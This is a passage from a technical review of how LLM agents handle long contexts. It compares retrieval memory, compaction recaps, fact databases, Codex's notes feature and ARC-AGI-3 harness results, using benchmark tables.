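The case that length itself causes errors is stronger when a model has to combine facts. Gao and colleagues lengthened inputs for Llama 3.1 8B from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding only the repeated filler sentence. Accuracy on the Google questions, most of which need one fact, barely changed, from 89.0% to 87.0%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 70.0%. The filler did not resemble the evidence, so competing text is an unlikely cause.

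In another experiment, Gao and colleagues shortened the input from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing only random Wikipedia passages, leaving in about 26,000 tokens of related passages. Accuracy rose about as much as when they removed related passages instead. Random passages may compete a little with the evidence, but this result is hard to explain without some effect of length. Both models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters.

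Stronger models seem to handle neutral filler much better. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Mohsen Arjmandi used BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in the text of old books, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Arjmandi kept all the facts and cut the other text until a quarter of the input remained.

| Model | Full input | A quarter of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |
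| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The two weaker models clearly improved. The changes for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are small enough to be due to chance, so the filler had little or no effect on them. Similarly, the lost-in-the-middle effect shrank as models got better.

Arjmandi did the same with GraphWalks, the test in which a model follows links through a long list. Deleting links that could not lead to the answer, in inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, did not change any of the four models' scores by a statistically significant amount. The deleted links had made the list longer and looked just like the ones the model needed, so at these lengths the errors may come mainly from the difficulty of the search itself. But with only 50 questions per model, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

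### Conflicting memos

For an official reading a pile of memos, the number that conflict may matter more than the total number. He can read forty routine memos and still find the one that gives the date of a meeting. If two memos give different dates, he may go on the wrong day even if the pile contains nothing else. A summary half as long as the pile doesn't resolve the conflict if it keeps both dates.

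Errors caused by competing text can be attention losses or handoff losses. Suppose an official has two memos with different dates and uses the outdated one. This is an attention loss if he overlooked a line saying that one memo replaces the other, and a handoff loss if the sender knew which date was current but did not write it down. Chroma's distractors belong to the first case, because the text contains enough information to rule them out. Liu's rival codes are closer to the second.

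Liu advises developers to remove duplicates and resolve contradictions before a text reaches the model, and to treat shortening it as less important. But a program that cleans up an agent's history this way has to identify which version of a file or plan is current. If it keeps the wrong one, the text no longer contains the contradiction that could have exposed the mistake.

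## Memory by search: retrieving from outside the window

Retrieval-augmented memory stores the full text and searches it later, so the agent doesn't have to decide early what to keep, as it does with compaction. This keeps most competing text out of the context. The agent can search again if the first passages don't help, but it can use only what the search finds.

### From stored text to an answer

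Suppose an agent looks after an online shop. In March an engineer tells it that the nightly backup locks the orders database from 2 to 3 a.m., so it should never run an import then. By June this message has left the window, and a user asks the agent to schedule a supplier's price import for a quiet hour of the night. A typical system works in six steps:

1. The harness saves the March conversation to storage.
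2. A program splits the stored text into passages. In one of its tests, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* used passages of 256 tokens, or about 190 words.
3. An embedding model, which represents meaning as numbers, turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. These vectors form the index.
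4. The agent writes a query, such as "best time for a nightly import", and the embedding model turns it into a vector too.
5. The program ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the query's.
6. The harness inserts the best few passages into the context, and the model answers.

The usual measure of a match is the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and the passage vector p:

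cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q · p is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |q| is the length of q. If the query is (3, 4) and the engineer's warning is (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For an unrelated passage at (4, −3), the cosine is 0. The ranking depends only on similarity, so a passage that is false or out of date can come first.

### How the warning can get lost

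The warning may never be saved. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has an optional feature that saves useful facts from earlier conversations. OpenAI's documentation page *Memories* says the feature skips short conversations, waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, and may delay an update when the user is close to a usage limit. If an engineer opens a conversation just to type one warning, the feature could easily miss it.

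Splitting can separate the warning from the words that give it meaning. If the boundary falls in the middle of the message, one passage names the orders database, and the next contains only "from 2 to 3 a.m., so never run an import then". Splitting can also separate a paragraph from its paper's title and authors' names. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* describes questions that identify a research paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title, which the paragraph with the answer may not contain. When the researchers put titles and abstracts back around the retrieved paragraphs, four of five models did better.

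The search may also rank the warning too low. In a test with news articles, each question required two to four facts from different articles. The ten top-ranked passages contained at least one of these facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. Probability accounts for much of this difference. If the search finds each of n facts independently with probability p, it finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n and all of them with probability p^n. If the first probability is 82%, the second is 33% for two facts and 8% for three. A search that finds each fact about half the time will therefore often fail on questions that need several facts, even if it looks good on simple ones.

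Search can rank an outdated message above the current one. Suppose the backup moves to 4 a.m. in May and the engineer reports the change. Storage now holds two nearly identical messages, and if the one from March ranks first, the agent avoids the old backup hour instead of the new one. Two recent benchmarks test for this. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, in which a correct answer must not rely on memories that later messages invalidated. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) evaluates the agent's actions rather than its answers, and its hardest tasks test whether the agent acts on the latest value.

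Finally, the warning may reach the context but have no effect. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo, which tests recall of long conversations, fell to 40–60% on MemoryArena, where later parts of a task depend on what the agent learned in earlier parts. MemoryArena's tasks are also harder in other ways, so unused memories may explain only part of the drop. Irrelevant passages can also do harm. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) found that models tended to give wrong answers based on such passages instead of admitting that the information was missing.

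If the warning never reaches the context in June, the failure is a handoff loss, even though the same model worked in March and the text may still be in storage. It is an attention loss if the warning reaches the context but the agent still schedules the import for 2:30 a.m.

### Searching or reading everything

A model that reads the whole text avoids the problems of splitting and ranking. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that retrieval costs less but reading everything works better when resources permit, although recent studies contradict one another.

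*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* compared the two methods in October 2026 on the same sets of eleven research papers. The models either read all eleven papers or received the three highest-ranked paragraphs. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | All eleven papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
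| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

Every model scored highest when it read everything, beating the better of the two search methods by 0.05 to 0.13. With only 38 questions, those gaps amount to between two and five answers, but the direction was the same for every model, and three open models in a larger test showed gaps of 0.07 to 0.24. Search returned only three paragraphs, and returning more might have narrowed the difference. With search, the models also declined to answer 24–40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13–18% when they read everything.

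The gap was much wider on the questions about news articles. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 44–60% correctly from ten retrieved passages and 78–86% when they read whole articles. That comparison favours reading, because the models received every article they needed along with 20 others, while the search had to go through all 609. The full collection is 1.2 million tokens, too long even for a one-million-token window.

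Hard questions can require a search to retrieve a large share of the text. In a million-character version of NoLiMa with two needles, the search had to return 920 passages, more than a fifth of the text, to reliably include both needles.

The main argument for search is that it costs less. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so each question about a full million-token window costs about $10, before any discount for text the service has already processed. Sending ten retrieved passages of 256 tokens each instead costs less than three cents.

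### Finding one lesson in 115 million tokens

Some histories are too long to fit in a model's context window. The original LongMemEval, a widely used memory test, had chat histories of about 115,000 tokens, which now fit easily into many windows. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with records of agents working on test versions of an online shop, its administration pages, a forum and a business program. The shorter history has 100 records and about 25 million tokens, and the longer one about 500 records and 115 million tokens.

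The 451 questions test what an experienced colleague would know: where things are on a page, what an action changes, how to do a common task, which assumptions are false on this site, and which traps recur (Wu and colleagues call these "gotchas"). For each question, the memory system returns at most 200,000 tokens of evidence, and the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers from that evidence.

| Memory system | 25M tokens | 115M tokens | Gotchas, 115M tokens | Seconds per search, 115M tokens |
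|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.8% | 0 |
| Search of raw excerpts | 42.8% | 38.1% | 24.2% | 0.1 |
| Search of excerpts and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 31.0% | 0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 34.5% | 25.8 |
| Codex | 69.9% | 68.7% | 51.7% | 185.8 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 44.9% | 139.9 |

Wu and colleagues built both AgentRunbook systems. In the R version, a model writes separate queries for raw excerpts, events and notes. The C version gives Codex a guide to the stored records and tools for inspecting them. Codex itself received the records as ordinary files that it could search and open repeatedly, much as agents read files selectively in NVIDIA's tests with short context windows.

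Searching in several steps helped, but not all of the advantage comes from the method, because Codex ran on GPT-5.4-mini while AgentRunbook-R used the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B to write its queries. Codex also took about three minutes to find the evidence for one question. When the history became more than four times as long, Codex lost only about one point, while the two simple searches lost about five.

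Almost every system scored lowest on gotcha questions. Poor search doesn't fully explain this. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the right excerpts and notes, it answered 86.3% of all questions correctly but only 46.7% of the gotchas. Judging by the percentages, the benchmark probably has only 29 gotcha questions, so one answer changes the score by more than three points. Even so, the models apparently had trouble recognizing that an earlier mishap applied to the current case.

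### The same facts in a window, a summary and a database

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, compared ways of keeping thousands of exact facts. Each artificial fact gave one measurement, for example that compound DRG-0042 acts on target TGT-017 with a binding affinity of 47.3 nM. The model had to return the exact number.

With all the facts in its window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly at up to 7,000 facts (194,984 tokens, or 97.5% of the window), except in one run out of five, which scored 97% at 3,000 and 5,000 facts. At 8,000 facts the input no longer fitted, and the service rejected it. Zahn and Chana found no lost-in-the-middle effect. They also tested 1,000 facts that were easy to confuse, in which the same drugs acted on slightly different mutations of the same genes, and Claude made no errors.

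GPT-4o did far worse. With 1,000 facts, it scored 93% in one run and zero in the other four. The zeros look more like refusals or a technical limit than a gradual loss of accuracy.

Each question named a compound and a target that together occurred in only one fact, so the model could find the answer by matching words. The same method worked for Liu and colleagues' lists of random identifiers, on which the much older Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect. Success on these tasks is weak evidence of success on harder ones. Zahn and Chana also wrote 19 questions that required two facts, such as finding the drug that inhibits two given proteins and then its measurement. With only 500 facts in the window, about 14,000 tokens, the model got six of the 19 right.

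Compaction hurt recall much more than length did. Claude condensed 2,000 facts into a summary of about 3,000 characters, 1/37 of the original length, and then tried to answer 20 questions from it. It got eight right and said it didn't have the information to answer the other twelve.

That 40% is suspiciously high, since it implies that the summary preserved about 800 facts in fewer than four characters each. When Zahn and Chana repeated the experiment at milder compression ratios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 25% with the text reduced to half its length and zero with it reduced to a fifth. Claude Opus scored 80% and 45% at the same ratios. GPT-5.4 scored zero at half the length, although a summary of that size could hold half of the facts word for word. The loss therefore depends on what the model writes in the summary as well as on the summary's length.

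Zahn and Chana also put 20 project rules into an 88-turn conversation and had the model summarize it repeatedly. With the full conversation, the model followed every rule. After one summary 91% of the rules survived, after two 62%, and after three 46%. Loss at each handoff should produce this pattern, but each round also compressed the text further, so repetition may not be the cause. The model detected that it lacked a measurement when someone asked for one, but it did not detect the missing rules and carried on with ordinary defaults.

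Zahn and Chana's remedy is to store each fact as a separate record, which they call a Knowledge Object. A record has a subject, a relation, a value and a note of its source. A hash function, which always produces the same code from the same input, turns the subject and the relation into a key:

key = SHA-256(subject, relation)

For each question, a small model picks out the subject and the relation, and the program fetches the record with the matching key. This worked every time in the main tests, with up to 10,000 facts, and cost $0.002 per question, compared with $0.57 when 7,000 facts were in the window. The records also raised the score on the two-fact questions from 6 to 15 out of 19, but the system breaks these questions into steps, which may have helped as much as the storage did. Accuracy fell to 80% on unusually phrased questions because the small model sometimes produced the wrong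 key.

Ordinary embedding search also found every one of the standard facts, at a lower cost than reading them all. It failed only on near-duplicates. Given four reports of the same drug tested on the same protein in different years, it ranked the right one first just 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Zahn and Chana fixed this by having the program check the average cosine similarity between the retrieved passages. If it is above 0.85, the program gives extra weight to exact matches on details such as the year, which put the right report first every time.

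These results come from researchers testing their own system on artificial data, where each fact had one value that never changed. The records may work less well for the shop's backup. If the small model chose a slightly different relation for the engineer's message in May, such as "maintenance time" instead of "backup time", the database would hold both hours under different keys.

### Notes and searchable windows in Codex

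When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added notes and search to Codex, which until then had compacted its history when the window filled. OpenAI made the change because each compaction can lose details, such as the cause of a failed repair or how some part of the program behaves. Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, so it doesn't have to repeatedly squeeze everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for details such as a requirement or a test result, even if they aren't in its notes.

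According to a user's forum post, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, Codex keeps the active context within a token budget, saves notes and history, and can open a fresh window with a command called "new_context". Users had to switch the feature on at launch, though OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. OpenAI's announcement gives no scores for Codex with and without the feature, so it is unclear how much it helps.

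The notes and the stored windows make up for each other's weaknesses. A note takes up space in every window, so it has to be short, but it can show Astra that something is worth looking up. The stored windows keep the original wording and the evidence behind each conclusion. March and Simon's receiver gets only the inferences and has no such record to consult. But if the notes don't mention an event, Astra has to think of searching for it unprompted.

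### The warning nobody looks up

An agent searches only when it notices that it needs to know something. The shop's agent might see that few customers visit at 2:30 a.m. and schedule the import for that time without searching. The engineer's warning would then have no effect, even though it was stored intact and up to date.

Duke University's teaching page *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* has a more ordinary example. Late in a long session, a user types "Make the chart clearer". The right response may depend on earlier decisions about which file has the complete totals and whether the 2026 data covers the whole year. The request doesn't mention files, totals or 2026, so a search based on its wording would probably miss these decisions.

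Most memory benchmarks can't measure whether an agent will search its memory unprompted, because their questions prompt it to search. Even the gotcha questions in LongMemEval-V2 consist of a message and a screenshot from an inexperienced worker, which signals that somebody wants advice. MemoryArena is closer to real work because the agent has to use what it learned earlier to carry out a task.

A company can have the same trouble with its archive. It may index a report on every accident and still repeat one because the engineer designing the next plant sees no reason to look. But she may remember that something went wrong with a similar valve years ago, or talk to a colleague who does. An agent with a fresh window has no such vague memory unless a note or an instruction supplies it.

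The best reply to this objection is that a harness can make the agent search before it acts, using the planned action as the query. "Run the import on the orders database at 2:30 a.m." closely resembles the engineer's warning, so the search would probably find it even though the agent didn't suspect a problem. A program can reliably enforce this search before every step, which few companies could do with their employees.

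Time limits how thorough these searches can be. At the speeds in LongMemEval-V2, searching before each of 500 actions would take two and a half minutes if the agent searched excerpts and notes, but almost 26 hours if Codex did the searching. A well-designed harness would reserve the slow search for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending mail. The search also has to connect an action with an earlier warning even when they share no words, for example when a user asked the agent to leave Maria's work alone and the command identifies her folder only by number.

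OpenAI advises Codex users to treat memories as an aid to recall and "not as the only source for rules that must always apply". It tells them to put required guidance in project documents such as AGENTS.md, the instruction file that Codex reads when it starts work. Codex doesn't have to search for a rule in that file or rely on a summary, which can lose standing instructions. But the file takes up part of every window, and as it grows, the model's attention is divided among more rules.

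## Working from notes: NVIDIA's short-context tests and ARC-AGI-3

Two tests from autumn 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how much an agent loses when it continues from its own notes. In NVIDIA's test, agents repaired software and looked up facts about as well when they repeatedly replaced their working history with a short recap as when they kept it. In the ARC Prize Foundation's test, GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar puzzle games. It had an almost perfect score when it kept its earlier reasoning, but did far worse when it kept only the notes it chose to write.

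### Full history, recaps and single actions

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a command line on which they took one action at a time. They compared three ways of handling the history:

- With full history, the harness adds every action and its result to one conversation until the task ends.
- With compaction at a threshold, the agent works the same way until the conversation reaches a set length. The model then writes a recap, and the harness opens a new conversation that contains only the instructions, the original task and the recap.
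- With compaction after every action, the agent acts once, sees the result, updates the recap and starts again in a new conversation.

With a setting such as 24K/18K, compaction begins at 18,000 tokens and the conversation cannot exceed 24,000, which leaves room for writing the recap.

The prompt for software tasks asks for a "concise handoff recap". The recap has to list the objective, the established facts with exact file paths and values, the changes made, the checks run, the approaches that failed and the remaining plan. It also has to separate observations from unverified ideas, which March and Simon's receiver usually can't do.

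Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries worked less well. Summaries tend to weight every fact equally and to emphasize whatever the history repeats, whether or not it matters later. The best recaps focused on what the remaining work would need and repeated the task exactly or nearly word for word.

### Small changes on six benchmarks

Tasks in the six long-horizon benchmarks take many actions, each depending on earlier ones. In the two versions of SWE-bench, the agent fixes real bugs in open-source software. Terminal-Bench consists of other command-line tasks. FRAMES questions require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. In τ²-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules, and BFCLv3 tests tool use over several requests. The table gives scores in percent, with the range across the three or four limits that Belcak and colleagues tried on each benchmark.

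| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, with recaps | GPT-5.6 Sol, full history | GPT-5.6 Sol, with recaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 68.8–74.8 | 84.4 | 84.6–88.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3 | 64.3–68.0 | 79.3 | 77.7–80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2 | 48.3–52.8 | 87.6 | 85.4–88.8 |
| FRAMES | 81.0 | 77.3–79.7 | 90.2 | 86.9–88.7 |
| BFCLv3 | 62.0 | 61.5–64.0 | 39.5 | 39.0–39.5 |
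| τ²-bench | 79.3 | 78.2–79.3 | 73.9 | 73.9–77.2 |

Using recaps instead of the full history changed Opus 4.5's scores by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4. Each model's score fell by more than two points in at most five of the 22 combinations of benchmark and limit. The biggest gain, 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench, is five tasks out of 89, so it could easily be due to chance. The losses on FRAMES are harder to attribute to chance, because both models lost points at every limit.

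Most of these tasks were fairly short. With full history, the median conversation ran to between 7,000 and 32,000 tokens on the five benchmarks with published lengths, although a few conversations exceeded 150,000. At the loosest limit, 48K/36K, the typical agent finished without compacting. Even at 16K/12K, it compacted only once or twice on most of the benchmarks. The averages therefore show little about an agent that has worked for days and compacted fifty times.

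Smaller open models performed less well with short contexts. At 16K/12K, all five that Belcak and colleagues tested lost points on SWE-bench Verified. Four lost between 3.6 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) and 13.4 points (Step 3.7 Flash). The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mainly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between recaps.

### One action per conversation

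Compacting after every action is a much harsher test because even a short task then involves many handoffs. Belcak and colleagues tried this on two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Best threshold | After every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
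| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

The middle column somewhat overstates performance because it shows the best of four settings, chosen after the results were known. With a new conversation for each action, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, three fewer than with full history. The longest conversation in a typical task held only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

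If each handoff had lost even 1% of the information the agent needed, and the agent had recovered none of it, only about 60% would have remained after 50 actions. The scores show no sign of such a loss, so either the recaps kept almost everything that mattered or the agents could recover what the recaps left out.

### The coin tosses

Belcak and colleagues describe a task that compaction is bound to disrupt. An agent has a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result. After many tosses and several rounds of compaction, the agent has to give the result of one particular toss.

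There are 2^n possible sequences of n tosses, and a recap of fixed length can distinguish only a limited number of them. As n grows, the agent must eventually lose results, however well it writes. If its recap preserves 1,000 of 5,000 tosses and somebody asks about one at random, the agent can answer from the recap 20% of the time and guesses correctly half of the rest, for 60% accuracy.

Belcak and colleagues answer that the harness can save every message outside the window and give the agent a tool for reading the record, so the agent can look up an entry such as toss 3,172 when it needs it. They conclude that a task may need its history without needing all of it in the context at once. Codex's searchable windows work on the same principle.

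That works for the coin tosses because the question itself prompts the search, unlike the request to schedule an import for the online shop. A record of messages also preserves only what the messages contained, which matters for the ARC Prize tests.

### Reading long inputs in pieces

The same approach lets an agent answer questions about a long document without loading all of it. Belcak and colleagues stored the text in files, and the agent searched them for names or phrases and read small passages around the matches. One reading tool returned at most 8,000 characters at a time. For a translation question about Kalamang, a language with a grammar book of about a million characters, the agent searched for a word from the sentence and then read 36 lines around one occurrence.

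The table compares this with putting the whole text into the conversation. The limit for the selective results was 16,000 tokens, except on the needle test, where it was 48,000.

| Test | Opus 4.5, whole text | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole text | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (several reports, cases or papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
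| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER, 256K and 500K | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (32 scattered numbers, all correct) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The largest gains are the least informative. Opus 4.5's window holds 200,000 tokens, fewer than any of the RULER inputs, so it can't have read them whole. GPT-5.6 Sol has a larger window, but its token count on BABILong also looks too low for it to have read every text whole. If a fifth of the 550 questions used texts of a million tokens, those alone would take about 110 million tokens, but the entire run used 69 million. A search program is also well suited to finding an odd sentence or a marked number, regardless of how well the model itself can attend to long text.

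LOONG and AA-LCR are closer to real work, and most of their inputs should fit in the models' context windows. But on LOONG the models wrote fewer than 250 tokens per question when they had the whole text, and more than 4,000 when they searched. Some of the gain from searching may therefore come from working through the problem in more steps. On LongBench v2 the models wrote similar amounts either way, and their scores were nearly the same.

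These results are better than those from the papers in the last section, where models did worse with search than when they read everything. In those papers, the search ran once and returned three paragraphs. An agent that can search again with different words is less likely to miss the evidence, and on these tests it needed very little of the text. The typical agent with GPT-5.6 Sol never had to compact its context.

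### What a long context costs

To generate a token, a model uses stored data on every earlier token. That data takes up memory on the graphics processors, so a server can handle fewer long requests at once. Belcak and colleagues measured how many tokens per second three open models could produce on the same hardware. Raising the context window from 16K to 256K reduced that rate by a factor of 3.6 for GLM-5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

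Providers usually charge the same price per token at any length within a wide range, so users rarely see this difference. For the two commercial models, Belcak and colleagues estimated what a price based on cost might be:

p(W) = P × [0.2 + 0.8 × (W − 16K) / (W_max − 16K)]

P is the list price, W is the conversation limit and W_max is the full window in the comparison. With a 48K-token limit, Opus 4.5 would cost about 34% of its list price per token. The estimated savings on the six long-horizon benchmarks are 2.2 to 8.8 times for Opus 4.5 and 2.4 to 5.0 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

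Those savings assume prices that no provider charged. At list prices, the tightest limit cut the cost of running SWE-bench Verified from $420 to $313 for Opus 4.5 but raised it from $168 to $203 for GPT-5.6 Sol, because writing recaps takes extra output. Selective reading saves money even at list prices, cutting Opus 4.5's bill on LOONG from $1,368 to $502.

### The same games under two harnesses

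ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that people can solve all of them. The score, from 0 to 100, compares the number of actions the player takes on each completed level with a human baseline, so a player who needs many experiments scores lower.

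The ARC Prize Foundation, whose president is Greg Kamradt of the needle test, runs the games under two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps the record of moves and the model's visible replies but discards the private reasoning after every action. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. The model can carry information forward by writing it in its reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra kept the private reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations.

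ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the score and the cost at each level of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
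| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Astra had the skill to play these games, since it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level when it kept its reasoning.

Keeping the reasoning was also cheaper at every effort level. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level under both harnesses. On those, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter, so the savings don't come only from runs in which it was stuck.

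Astra's notes were careful and used a shorthand it invented for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. Another listed which mechanisms to extend or retract and in what order.

More effort helped a lot under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a likely reason. When OpenAI's researchers looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's games in July, they saw that the model had to reinterpret the game at every turn because it could not see its earlier thinking. A model that thinks longer at each turn can reconstruct more of that earlier thinking.

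Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as it did at low effort, which breaks the pattern. This is a guess, but it may have reasoned in the visible reply instead, which the Standard harness keeps. Chance may also account for part of the difference, because ARC Prize publishes only one run per setting.

The gap between Provider Adapter and Standard scores persisted after Astra's first version. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that, in the foundation's December results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%.

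### Whether the agent can look again

Neither Belcak and colleagues nor ARC Prize tested why their results differ. One interpretation is that the tasks keep their state in different places. An agent that repairs software leaves its edits in files, so if the recap omits something, the agent can reopen the file or rerun the failing test. In an unfamiliar game, the board shows where the pieces are, but the rules the player has worked out exist only in its reasoning unless it writes them down. It can repeat an experiment to rediscover a rule, but the extra actions lower its score.

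FRAMES may lie in between. An agent can reopen a Wikipedia article after a recap, but it first has to detect that the recap left out a fact, and its answer usually depends on several articles. A small loss at every limit is roughly what one would expect.

Raimondas Lencevicius of Microsoft tested the idea directly in *When the Harness Decides Success* (2026). In short simulated jobs, the agent saw a fact early on and needed it much later to choose among ten options, after the harness had dropped the early turns. In half of the jobs, the agent could use a lookup action to see the fact again.

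| Model and harness | Fact could not be seen again | Fact could be looked up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, full history | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| GPT-6 Luna, old turns dropped | 15 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, full history | 200 of 200 | 198 of 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, old turns dropped | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

When the fact was gone, GPT-6 Luna guessed and Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to choose. Lencevicius points out that these failures prove little, because a model can't use a fact it no longer has. The more important result is that when the fact could be looked up, both models detected that it was missing and retrieved it nearly every time, with no drop in their scores. The tasks made this easy, since the agent faced a question it plainly couldn't answer without the fact.

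Lencevicius also cites two studies consistent with this. Fan and colleagues found that coding agents were no more accurate when the harness let them recover removed text. Mehta and Datta found that agents' scores in ALFWorld, a simulated household, fell from 56.7% to 22.0% when the harness simply dropped old turns.

In another run, Lencevicius told GPT-6 Luna that it could write down anything to carry forward, using the same wording as ARC's Standard harness. Its success on facts it could not see again rose only from 7.5% to 28.5%. The notes contained the fact in 21.5% of the jobs, and the model used it every time, so the problem was choosing what to write down without knowing which detail it would need.

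Combining notes with summaries that replaced the dropped turns worked better, but unevenly. The model succeeded in 92% of jobs when it had derived the fact from clues, but in only 43% when it had just seen the fact. March and Simon's account that people pass on inferences and leave out the evidence would predict this. Lencevicius treats the comparison as exploratory, and a model may instead be more likely to repeat something it has already spelled out.

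### Two changes at once

The Provider Adapter differs from the Standard harness in at least two ways. It keeps the private reasoning, and it replaces old turns with a summary instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's figures for Astra don't show how much each difference affects the score. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI made both changes, so that result doesn't show their separate effects either.

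Lencevicius analyzed the two harnesses using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games and found a third difference: only the Standard harness prompts the model to write notes.

| Old turns | Invitation to write notes | Earlier reasoning | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| Summarized | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
| Summarized | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
| Summarized (Provider Adapter) | No | Kept | 71.8 |

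Replacing dropped turns with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses, although the model still lost its private reasoning after each action. If the same holds for Astra, the two tests contradict each other much less than they seem to. The agents in NVIDIA's tests also worked from summaries, and the model had a separate turn to write each one. Under the Standard harness, the model has to put its notes in ordinary replies before the old turns are dropped.

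The figures are too unreliable to settle how much the private reasoning matters. Without the invitation to write notes, adding the reasoning raised the mean from 36.3 to 71.8, which is 57% of the gap. But that share depends heavily on one game, where two runs without the reasoning scored 71.4 and 18.1. Lencevicius counted the lower score, after changing a limit on the length of summaries. Using the higher score reduces the share to 35%. Two runs of the Standard harness on the same game also differed widely, scoring 58.2 and 18.1. Lencevicius had also chosen games in which the published gap was large.

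Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar conditions rather than lost knowledge. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in context, so a harness that removes it puts them in a situation unlike their training, much as gaps in the positions did in the masking experiments. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned an empty reply or called a nonexistent tool 39 times in the runs with summaries but no earlier reasoning, and never in 737 steps with the Provider Adapter.

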